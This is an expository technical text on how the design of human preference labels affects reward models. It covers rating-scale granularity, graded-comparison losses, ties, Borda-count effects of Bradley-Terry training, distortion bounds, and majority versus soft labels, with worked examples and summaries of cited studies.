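
### How many steps are enough

A finer scale might seem the obvious cure for lost detail. Cox (1957) studied how to condense measurements into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and gave recommendations for quantities that follow a normal distribution. *Optimal Grouping Criteria*, which applies the idea to gauges that sort factory parts by size, gives figures for different numbers of groups. Here, "information" measures how precisely a set of labels determines an average:

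| Answers on the scale | Information kept about the average | Labels worth 100 exact measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 157 |
| 3 | 81% | 123 |
| 4 | 88% | 113 |
| 5 | 92% | 109 |
| 6 | 94% | 106 |
| 7 | 96% | 105 |

A two-answer scale keeps about 64% of the information in exact measurements if people's judgments follow a normal distribution and the cut-point is at the average. Suppose the judgments of a reply have a standard deviation of 1, and half of them are above the cut-point and give a thumbs up. If the average rises by a small amount δ, the share of thumbs up rises by about 0.4δ, because the normal curve has a height of 1/√(2π), or 0.399, at its centre. With *n* labels, chance alone moves the share by about 0.5/√*n*. Dividing by 0.399 gives an uncertainty of about 1.25/√*n* in the estimated average, compared with 1/√*n* for exact measurements. Information is the inverse square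 of uncertainty, so the two-answer scale keeps about 1/1.25² of it, or 2/π without rounding.

Adding a third answer therefore helps a lot, but going from five answers to seven gains less than four percentage points. Even a slider with unlimited steps would add only about 9% to what five answers provide. A developer with a five-point scale would usually do better to ask about another quality than to add steps. For example, the annotator who gave reply A a 3 for overall quality could rate its warmth 5 and its correctness 2, which no finer overall scale would reveal.

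The table assumes that a developer knows the cut-points and has placed them as well as possible. With five answers, the best placement has about 30% of people choosing the middle one and 11% choosing each end. The table also concerns only the average of judgments that vary. Extra steps help more when one consistent annotator rates each reply once, because they separate replies that would otherwise share a rating. They also help more if the developer wants to know how widely opinions are spread. A two-answer scale keeps only 30% of the information about the spread, and a five-answer scale keeps 82%.

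It is hard to keep cut-points well placed because chatbots improve. If 90% of people give a reply a thumbs up, the same formula shows that their labels keep 34% of the information about its average, compared with 64% for a well-placed cut-point. At 99%, they keep 7%. Longer scales also lose information. Suppose 70% of people give a reply 5 out of 5, 20% give it a 4, and the rest give it a 3 (5%), a 2 (3%) or a 1 (2%). Their ratings keep about 64% of the information, no more than a well-placed thumbs up or down.

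Villemaud and colleagues' formula contains a similar penalty. If 90% of replies are in the top fifth of the quality range but people's thresholds are spread evenly over the whole range, the total misplacement is about four times as large as when the two distributions match.

Kharyal and colleagues deal with this by changing the scale during training. While the robot is clumsy, annotators can use several classes for poor behaviour. As it improves, the system merges these into one "low quality" class and adds new classes at the top. This also allows for people adjusting their standards over time, but a 3 from the first week no longer means the same as a 3 from the last.

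### Putting "slightly better" into a loss

Graded comparisons avoid the crowding at the top, because annotators can always say which of two excellent replies is better. They also cancel an annotator's general strictness, which affects both replies equally. But one person's "slightly better" may still be another's "much better". Wang and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed on the HelpSteer2 comparisons. Their statistic is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large differences more than small ones. Agreement was only 0.489 for the raw answers. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs where even these were more than two points apart, but removing the answers that differ most is bound to raise agreement.

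According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta asked annotators for four levels of preference when it built Llama 3, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the other two.

Three modified versions of the Bradley-Terry loss keep the grades. Let *d* be the score of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one, and let *m* be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

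margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(d)

soft-label loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, requires a larger score gap for the same loss when the preference is stronger. For a pair graded "much better" with a score gap of 3, the loss is 0.69, which is what plain Bradley-Terry gives for a gap of zero. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which has the same effect as including a pair *m* times in the data. A soft label replaces the definite winner with a probability *p*, for example 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better". Unlike the other two, the soft-label loss is lowest at a finite gap even for a single label, at 1.1 for "slightly better" and 2.9 for "much better".

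In each case the developer has to make up the numbers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* instead estimates the cut-points from the data, using a standard statistical method called the ordered logit model. It assumes that an annotator perceives the true score gap plus some random error, which follows the logistic distribution, and then picks the label for the interval where the result falls. Now let *d* be A's score minus B's, whichever reply won. If the interval for "A is slightly better" runs from *t*₁ to *t*₂, then

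P(A is slightly better) = σ(t₂ − d) − σ(t₁ − d)

With a gap of 1 and cut-points at 0.5 and 1.5, this is σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) = 0.6225 − 0.3775, or about 0.245. If the cut-points for B mirror those for A, the chance of "equal" is 20% and the chance of any label favoring B is 18%. Training adjusts the cut-points and the reward model together to minimize the negative log probability of the label the annotator chose.

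Multiplying all scores and cut-points by the same positive number leaves every reply in the same interval. If the model already puts every training pair in the right interval, scaling up the scores and cut-points always lowers the loss, so training never converges. The team therefore adds a penalty for large cut-points.

The earlier example of the letter to an employer shows how the losses differ. Suppose nine annotators in ten find A slightly better, while the tenth has checked the leave clause and prefers B. The table shows the score gap in A's favour that minimizes each loss, depending on how strongly the tenth annotator prefers B. The soft labels are those given above, and the ordered logit model has cut-points at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5.

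| Loss | Tenth annotator: B slightly better | Tenth annotator: B much better |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Margin | 3.10 | 3.08 |
| Scaled | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Soft-label | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Ordered logit | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Scores are comparable only along each row, since the losses produce scores on different scales. Only the scaled loss responds much to the strength of the tenth annotator's objection. In the margin and ordered logit losses, a label that contradicts the current scores pulls the gap back with a force that levels off, so "much better" pulls barely harder than "slightly better". In the soft-label loss, the stronger label lowers the target probability for A only from 0.70 to 0.68. The scaled loss responds more because it counts one "much better" as three "slightly betters", which again assumes equal steps. So a model that learns its cut-points may predict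 annotators' labels more accurately and still give little weight to the one annotator who noticed the serious mistake.

### How much the newer losses help

Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 comparisons with the scaled loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench. Regression on ratings scored 93.0, and plain Bradley-Terry scored 1.5 points below that. The margin loss did no better than plain Bradley-Terry. The team concluded that the format of the labels matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in them.

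The choice of loss made less difference to the team's chatbots. Those trained with DPO versions of the plain, margin and scaled losses scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with a margin of error of almost three points.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tests the ordered logit model with three base models and two HelpSteer datasets, and scores each combination on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another test of reward models. In the version that worked best, the cut-points for the two replies mirror each other. That version beat the best of the three older losses in seven of the twelve comparisons, by up to 4.1 points, and lost the other five by up to 3.9.

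Comparing the ordered logit model with the best of the three older losses is a harsh standard, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which of them to pick. Averaged over all twelve comparisons, the ordered logit model scored 71.1, against 69.4 for the scaled loss, 69.1 for the margin loss and 66.8 for soft labels. But the team trained each model only once, so we can't tell how much of the difference is luck, and another result suggests that some of it may be. Letting the cut-points for the two replies differ lowered the average to 67.6, though it adds only three parameters to models that have at least seven billion. The team takes this drop as evidence that human preferences are symmetric, but it could equally mean that scores vary by several points by chance.

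They also checked whether the model can predict the grades. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The higher figures in the main text, about 55% and 85%, are for validation data from HelpSteer3. In HelpSteer2, 22% of pairs have an overall grade of zero and another 33% are one step away, so a program that always answered "equal" would score about 22% and 55%. Compared with that baseline, the model has learned something about preference strength, but not much.

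The team argues that the cut-points have to be learned together with the scores. As evidence, they fitted cut-points to models already trained with the older losses. The margin loss gave the best results, with 16.1% of predictions exactly right and 48.7% within one level. Both figures are worse than always answering "equal", so these models are a very weak baseline. On the training pairs, the same margin model got 77.8% within one level. The cut-points probably suited the large score gaps on pairs the model had already seen and didn't work for new ones.

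The most striking claim is that errors became 87% smaller on average. On RewardBench, a plain Bradley-Terry model misranked 433 pairs, scoring the worse reply 3.83 points higher on average. The ordered logit model misranked 282, by an average of 0.50 points. The drop in the number of errors is a real improvement, but this comparison uses the base model and dataset where the new method had its largest lead on RewardBench.

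The sizes of the two models' errors can't be compared directly, because their scores are in different units. The penalty on cut-points keeps the ordered logit model's scores small, but a Bradley-Terry model has no comparable constraint. One that Wang and colleagues trained gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry scores by 7.6 would reduce the average error to 0.50 without changing any rankings. In reinforcement learning, this has the same effect as strengthening the penalty for moving away from the original model, which developers set anyway. A fair test would divide each model's errors by its typical gap on correctly ranked pairs. The team doesn't report those gaps, so the 87% reduction may be largely or entirely an effect of scale.

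If people read the scores as log-odds, the difference does matter. A gap of 3.83 in the wrong direction means the Bradley-Terry model gave the wrong answer a probability of 98%, compared with 62% for a gap of 0.50. But rescaling could correct that overconfidence too.

The experiments also don't show that learned cut-points work for both strict and lenient annotators. The model has one set of cut-points for everybody. To imitate annotators with the wrong cut-points, the team randomly moved labels up or down by one level. RewardBench scores hardly changed, even when every label had moved. But random shifts in both directions mostly cancel out, and a shift of one level can't turn a preference for A into a preference for B. An annotator who is always reluctant to say "much better" would shift labels in a consistent direction, and the effect would depend on which pairs she received.

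### Graded labels as estimates of a vote

Liu and colleagues defend graded labels on other grounds, with a theory of labelling that the soft-label loss had lacked. They convert each label into a number *Z*: 1 if the first reply is better, 0 if it is worse, 0.5 for a tie, and a value such as 0.75 for "slightly better". They then assume that for every pair, the average of *Z* across annotators equals the share of the population that prefers the first reply. This condition, called marginal unbiasedness, allows individual annotators to be far off as long as their errors cancel.

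Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B. If annotators have to pick a winner, the condition requires 80% of them to pick A. If they can also declare a tie, 60% might pick A and 40% declare a tie. This also meets the condition, because a tie counts as half a vote for A and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Under this condition, plain choices and graded labels lead to the same reward model if the data are unlimited. Graded labels need less data to approach that model because they vary less around their average. In the example, allowing ties reduces the variance of *Z* from 0.16 to 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that graded labels that meet the condition never make a reward model more prone to fit random noise than plain choices do, and usually make it less so. Collecting more plain choices would also bring this benefit. In this theory, "slightly better" is a more efficient way to estimate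 a percentage, but it adds no information about preference strength beyond what a large enough vote would provide.

People probably don't use the labels this way. Almost everyone prefers a thank-you note without a spelling mistake to the same note with one, so the average *Z* for that pair should be close to 1. Yet annotators could reasonably all call the corrected note "slightly better". The average would then be 0.75, and the reward model would learn that a quarter of people prefer the misspelled note.

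Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the reply. This might make the labels fit the theory, but annotators would then be predicting how many people would prefer a reply. They also could not use "slightly better" for a small improvement that everyone agrees on.

Their experiments show how much graded labels could help if the condition held. The team used an existing reward model's probability for each pair to generate labels that met the condition exactly. A small Llama model trained on plain choices scored 76.7% on RewardBench. It scored 80.2% with a tie option, 81.0% with five labels, and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. A small Gemma model went from 82.4% to 85.8% with ties, gained almost nothing more from five labels, and reached 87.0% with the exact probabilities. Adding a third answer brought most of the gain,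 as it did for the information kept by rating scales. On new pairs from the training source, the kind of label changed accuracy by about half a percentage point or less.

### What to do with ties

A tie is useful because it indicates that two scores should be close, which a forced winner cannot. The soft-label loss handles it by setting *p* to 0.5, so the loss is lowest when the gap is zero. The Rao-Kupper model of 1967 gives ties a probability of their own. It multiplies the losing side's weight in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number λ of at least 1:

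P(A ≻ B) = e^(r_A) / ( e^(r_A) + λ e^(r_B) )

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. The probability that B wins has the same form with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. If λ is 2 and the scores are equal, each of the three outcomes has probability one third.

The formula can be rewritten as σ(d − ln λ), which makes it an ordered logit model with cut-points at ln λ and −ln λ. Training can therefore learn λ from the data, and more labels just mean more cut-points. This addresses Liu and colleagues' objection that λ is one more setting to tune and that five labels would need several.

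To find out how many ties are useful, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on 32,768 pairs and varied the proportion of ties. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, accuracy on new pairs from the same source rose from 92.2% to 93.4% for the Llama model and from 93.6% to 94.7% for the Gemma model. Results on RewardBench were mixed, and both models did slightly worse with half the data tied than with none. When all the pairs were ties, accuracy fell below 50%, since a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every reply the same score.

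The zeros in HelpSteer2 are a different kind of tie, since they arise only when annotators disagree. Wang and colleagues did not offer a tie option because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences rather than avoid choosing. *Beyond Binary Preferences* nevertheless treats a zero as a judgment that the replies are about equal, or as uncertainty about which is better.

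## Pooling many people and criteria into one label

When annotators disagree about two replies, a reward model usually has no information about why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include who gave the label, what criterion the annotator had in mind, and whether she was paying attention.

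A single person can also judge by conflicting criteria. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot responses on five qualities. Of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as "toxic". An annotator's overall verdict on such a response depends on which quality the annotator considers more important.

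### Bradley-Terry training as an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. The company behind it asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather see something else.

Suppose other content is worth 1 point more than the aid information to 80% of users, and 10 points less to the remaining 20%, who can't afford college without aid. The average difference is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, so the aid information is better by 1.2 points per user. But each user gets one vote per comparison, and 80% of the votes go to the other content. Bradley-Terry training fits σ(*d*) = 0.8, so the other content's reward is higher by *d* = ln 4, or about 1.4. Reinforcement learning would then teach the chatbot to leave the aid information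 out.

More votes wouldn't help, because the votes would be the same if the 20% lost only 2 points each, and then the other content really would be better, by 0.4 points on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context.

With two options, the one with more votes wins. With more than two, the result depends on the Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule:

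BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ p(a, b)

Here n is the number of options, and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins. The sum runs over every option b, including a itself, with p(a, a) set to one half. The Borda count is an option's average win rate. The theorem is that Bradley-Terry training ranks options by Borda count if the data are unlimited, every pair appears equally often, and the model can give any option any score.

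Training converges on scores that make each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so that Σ σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ p(a, b). If option a has a higher score than option c, every term in a's sum on the left is larger than the matching term in c's, so a must also have won more often.

This can produce odd results. In the example of the letter to an employer, suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B. The dataset also contains reply D, a copy of B that misspells the employer's name. A's supporters rank the replies A, B, D, and B's supporters rank them B, D, A.

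| Reply | Win rate against A | Against B | Against D | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| D | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 | −1.24 |

B ends up ahead of A, although A would beat either of the others in a head-to-head vote. Without D, a bad reply that B always beats, A would have led B by 0.4, even with everyone's preferences between A and B unchanged. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

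Annotators could also exploit the rule. If A's supporters falsely said they preferred D to B, B's Borda count would drop to 0.43 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who want to influence a chatbot therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Borda count can rank options in the same order as average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does if hidden context scatters people's utilities around the average independently and in the same way for every option. The aid example breaks this condition because a few people care enormously about one option.

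They also show that the Borda count averages percentiles. For each person, it takes the share of options she likes less than the one being scored, so a loss of 10 points counts no more than a loss of 1 if both drop the option below the same number of others. This hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme views.

Regression on ratings would recover the average utility if people could report their utilities directly, but a five-point scale may be too narrow for that. Suppose the well-off students rate the aid information 3 and the other content 4, while the low-income students rate them 5 and 1, the largest difference the scale allows. Both options then average 3.4.

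### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation *s*. When an annotator prefers reply a to reply b, the loss is

−log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

where Φ turns its input into a probability, much as σ does in Bradley-Terry. A reply that often beats good replies and loses to poor ones gets a wide spread. In the other version, the model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

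The method also gives a statistic for the whole dataset, r², which is the variance of the mean scores across replies divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a reply. An r² of 1 would mean that the text of the replies explains all the variation in scores, while a low r² suggests that hidden context affects the scores.

One test used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by which reply was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The reward model wasn't given the criterion that applied to each pair.

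| Training data | r², normal distribution | r², separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, but r² is only useful for comparing datasets within the same version, because 0.53 indicates mixed data in one column and a single criterion in the other.

Using the spread can also make a reward model more cautious. Some prompts try to trick a chatbot by making a harmful answer look like the helpful one. Scoring replies by the low end of their range instead of the mean made the reward model favor such answers less often. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell by two points in one version and did not fall in the other.

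A wide spread shows that people or criteria conflict, but not how much each side stands to gain or lose. In the aid example, the votes split 80 to 20 whether the minority loses 10 points or 2. The impossibility result also applies to this method.

### How much pooling can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility a training method can lose this way. It defines distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

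Their analysis covers one prompt and an unlimited number of users. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user makes errors according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, choosing x over y with probability σ( β(u(x) − u(y)) ). The number β measures how reliably people pick the reply they like better, and is the same for everyone. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

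F = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Standard RLHF can do worse than F but never worse than F², provided that training may move the model as far as it likes.

| β | Chance of choosing a perfect reply over a worthless one | F | F² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their errors then reveal less about how much they care.

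The proof that F is unavoidable uses a population much like the college applicants, with β = 5. In it, 20% of users value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special reply at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special reply, and the majority chooses it 38% of the time because it values the replies almost equally. The special reply therefore wins 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378, or almost exactly half, of its comparisons, and so does every other reply. The special reply is worth 0.2 on average and the others 0.08, but the win rates don't reveal this difference, so a method can only guess. If there are many replies, it will almost certainly pick one whose average value is 2.5 times lower than the special reply's.

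Nash learning from human feedback does achieve F. It looks, without using scores, for a model whose replies no other achievable model could beat more than half the time. In the example with the misspelled copy, it would choose A. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method keeps the same guarantee when the trained model has to stay close to the original one, as it usually does in practice.

Standard RLHF has no such protection. Suppose β is 10 and there are three replies. Nearly everyone values the first at 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0, while two people in 10,000 value only the third. If almost all comparisons involve the first reply, the other two lose nearly every time, and those two people are enough to give the third a slightly better record than the second. Suppose also that the original model almost never writes the first reply and training can't change that. RLHF then leads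 the model to give the third reply rather than the second, even though the second is 500 times better on average. This example depends on annotators mostly comparing against a reply that the model hardly ever writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the comparisons come from the model's usual output.

### What a little more information buys

Several papers from 2026 look for ways around these limits. The most direct is to give the model the hidden context. If a chatbot knows which students have low incomes, it can show the aid information to them and something else to the rest. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves the bound F for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average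 distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The test used comparisons simulated from the ratings, assuming that people choose as Bradley-Terry predicts.

Asking about different trade-offs can help even if annotators stay anonymous. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a reply is a list of features and that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. Suppose the well-off students put a weight of −0.1 on aid information and nearly 1 on style, while the low-income students put nearly 1 on aid information. The average weight on aid information is then about 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.12, which favors including it. The paper proves that one comparison per person is enough to find such averages. This works because some pairs trade aid information off against style, and the low-income students will accept bad style to get that information.

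This is consistent with the impossibility result because Ge and colleagues make stronger assumptions. They assume that everyone's weights have the same overall size, so nobody can care more about everything than anyone else does. They also assume that the developer can produce a pair of replies that differ in any chosen mixture of features.

One comparison per person still doesn't show how divided people are. If half the population wants the exact opposite of the other half, every comparison splits evenly, whatever the dispute is about. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, and that one graded question, which asks whether the person *strongly* prefers the first reply, is also enough. In the divided population, half the people say yes when the question concerns the disputed issue, and nobody does when it concerns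 something unrelated. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold for "strongly", which isn't true of real annotators.

Response times could help in a similar way. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a model from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other builds up at random until it reaches a threshold. Evidence tends to reach the threshold sooner when the preference is stronger. They prove that weighting each choice by its response time recovers the population's average preference, even if every annotator is anonymous and chooses only once. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. The method worked on simulated data and on a dataset of choices between payments at different times, but neither involves reading long replies. In the chatbot data that Kaufmann and colleagues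 used, response times mostly tracked the length of the text.

Even if we knew everyone's utilities perfectly, we would still have to decide how to combine them. If only 5% of students needed the aid information, average utility would be 0.45 points higher with the other content, but those students would lose 10 points each. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to maximize average welfare while capping the harm to any person or group, again assuming that utilities are weighted sums of features. More data can't settle whether to set a cap or how high it should be, because those are moral questions.

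### Reducing several votes to a majority

The examples so far use every vote in training. Many developers instead collect several votes on each pair and keep only the winner, which hides the minority more, and increasingly so as they add annotators. If 80% of annotators prefer an option, it wins a majority among three random annotators 89.6% of the time, and among five 94.2% of the time. The fitted lead rises from 1.39 with single votes to 2.15 with majorities of three and 2.79 with majorities of five.

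The same arithmetic is the best argument for majority labels. If two replies differ on a point of fact, and each annotator independently gets it right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. The minority labels here are mistakes that a developer should want to remove. But this works only if most annotators are right. If 90% of them overlook the leave clause in the letter example, a majority of three will favor the wrong reply 97% of the time.

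The value of a majority label depends on how much of the disagreement comes from error. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, separate errors, such as misread instructions or a slip of the mouse, from real differences in judgment. They cite a study that found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and attributed less than a quarter of it to pure error. They concede that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

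An alternative is to give careless annotators less weight. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes a method that estimates each worker's reliability together with the reward scores. This makes sense for people who click at random, but a method that infers reliability from agreement with a shared set of scores would also treat the low-income students as unreliable, because they consistently vote against the majority.

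### Experts, crowdworkers and plural answers

The majority label also depends on whom the developer hires. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In a second dataset, with judgments from a benchmark's authors and from recruited experts, the figure was 8.5%.

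The 9.2% is better read as the effect of hiring a different handful of people than as the effect of expertise alone. With two people in each group, some reversals would happen even if both groups had the same tastes. For example, if people are evenly split over a pair of replies, two groups that are each unanimous will contradict each other half the time. The experts also disagreed among themselves on 50.1% of all pairs.

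When Jha ranked the six chatbots in each dataset, both groups of annotators produced the same order. Reversals in opposite directions largely cancel out in an average. But the match was partly luck, since two of the chatbots in MultiPref were only 0.8 percentage points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that changing the annotators would alter the order of six chatbots 28% of the time, of ten chatbots 86% of the time, and of twenty almost always.

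Jha conjectures that reward models are more exposed than rankings because they train on individual pairs. Random reversals should partly cancel in reward models too, since a model learns from many similar pairs, but consistent differences between groups of annotators won't. If experts tend to check leave clauses and crowdworkers tend not to, the reward model will learn the habits of whichever group the developer hired.

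Choosing a single winner can also hide agreement that several replies are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark replies as acceptable or not, with three replies to each prompt and three judges for each reply. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one reply. In one example, the date of Malaysia's independence, both 1957 and 1963 can be right, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

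Chua and colleagues argue that the extra replies reflect different cultural and historical points of view. The 79% is weak evidence for this. Participants accepted 65% of everything they read, and if each judgment had been random, with an independent 65% chance of "acceptable", about 80% of the prompts would still have had several accepted replies. The participants' written explanations are better evidence of distinct viewpoints. The 79% does show that choosing a single winner would have misrepresented these judges, who accepted more than one reply to most prompts. Asking for a thumbs up or down on each reply would have avoided the problem.

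### Effects on trained models

Ali and colleagues tested how these choices affect a finished chatbot. Participants gave 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761 responses, about three per response. The team turned the ratings into several training sets, used DPO to train seven language models on each, and had another AI model score the toxicity of the trained models' responses.

| Ratings kept | Reduction in toxicity score |
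|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating of each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First participant's rating | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and the team concludes that disagreement carries a useful signal. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, because keeping every rating gives about three times as many as keeping one per response. The unanimous set was also very small, since participants disagreed on 85% of the responses.

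Averaging, like majority voting, leaves one rating per response, so the amount of data can't explain why averages did so well. Both methods hide who disagreed, but an average still reflects the minority's ratings. For example, ratings of 1, 1 and 4 have an average of 2 but a majority rating of 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence against majority voting on graded ratings, but it doesn't show that a model must be trained on the individual votes.

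The team also merged the five answers on the rating scale into three or two. The reduction in toxicity fell from 0.242 with five answers to 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-answer version dropped every neutral rating, so it too had less data. The raters' gender had a smaller effect, with models trained on women's ratings scoring 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

Lower toxicity is also a narrow measure of success, because it doesn't show whether the people in the minority would have been happier with the result.

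### Soft labels and variance-aware models

Soft labels are the simplest alternative to majority labels. If 80% of annotators prefer one reply, a soft label of 0.8 gives the same Bradley-Terry loss as averaging the loss over the individual votes. The fitted lead returns to 1.39, which removes the exaggeration that majority labels cause. But soft labels also bring back the Borda count, and the college chatbot would still leave out the aid information.

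When an item has only a few votes, the share of annotators who chose each label is unreliable. Three annotators can't produce a share of 80%, for example. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, found that when votes were few, an image classifier learned better from individual votes, shown one at a time, than from soft labels, which record those shares. With the full set of votes, the two methods worked equally well.

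Soft labels have had mixed results in text classification. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments that leave a premise unstated, a model trained with soft labels found 70.6% of the most disputed kind, compared with 60.8% for a model trained without them, though the two models also had different training objectives. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexist comments in Arabic, soft labels had more effect on which comments the model and the annotators agreed on than on how closely they agreed overall. The models were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at identifying the comments people disagreed about.

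Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley-Terry model can represent a split vote only by moving the two replies' scores closer together. An even split gives both replies the same score, whether they are practically identical or half the annotators love the first and hate the second while the other half feel the opposite. A model that also learns a spread for each reply, like those of Siththaranjan and colleagues, could give the divisive replies wider spreads.

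Comparisons alone don't determine how large those spreads are, though, because doubling every mean and every spread would leave the predicted votes the same. The order of the replies would also stay the same, whether a developer ranks them by their mean or by the low end of their range. The unknown scale matters when someone wants to know whether a spread is large in absolute terms.

Fang and colleagues set the scale with two extra labels for each reply that record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. For example, suppose the bars are at 1 and 3. If 84% of judgments put a reply above the low bar and 16% above the high one, a normal distribution must have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is 2, so people disagree more about that reply.

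The team reports better reward models and better chatbots on four datasets with many split votes, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, the extra labels came from other reward models and AI judges. These gave each reply one overall score, which the team compared with the two bars. Such a score already merges different people's views, so the learned spreads may partly reflect how hard the score was to predict. To measure disagreement between people, several people would have to judge each reply against the two bars.

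## Labels that omit the reasons

An annotator who picks reply B for the grieving employee may have weighed its accuracy, its tone, its length, and whether it told the user what she wanted to hear. The label "B" combines these factors without recording how much each one mattered. Annotators who judge by different criteria make the reasons harder to recover, but they would be unclear even if everyone agreed and nobody made mistakes, because replies that are better in one respect usually differ in others too.

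### When the warm replies are also the correct ones

Suppose a reward model scores replies by two features, each of which is either 0 or 1:

r = a × warmth + b × correctness

In every training pair, one reply is warm and correct and the other is cold and incorrect. Annotators choose the warm, correct one 90% of the time. The score gap in every pair is a + b, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when a + b = ln 9, or about 2.2. Many combinations of weights achieve this:

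| Weight on warmth (a) | Weight on correctness (b) | Gap in training pairs | Lead of a warm, wrong reply over a cold, correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −2.2 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 3.2 | −1.0 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

All four reward models fit every label equally well, including the last one, which penalizes correct answers. Their predictions differ only on new cases where warmth and correctness conflict, such as the two replies about bereavement leave. We can identify the sum of the weights from these data, but not the difference between them.

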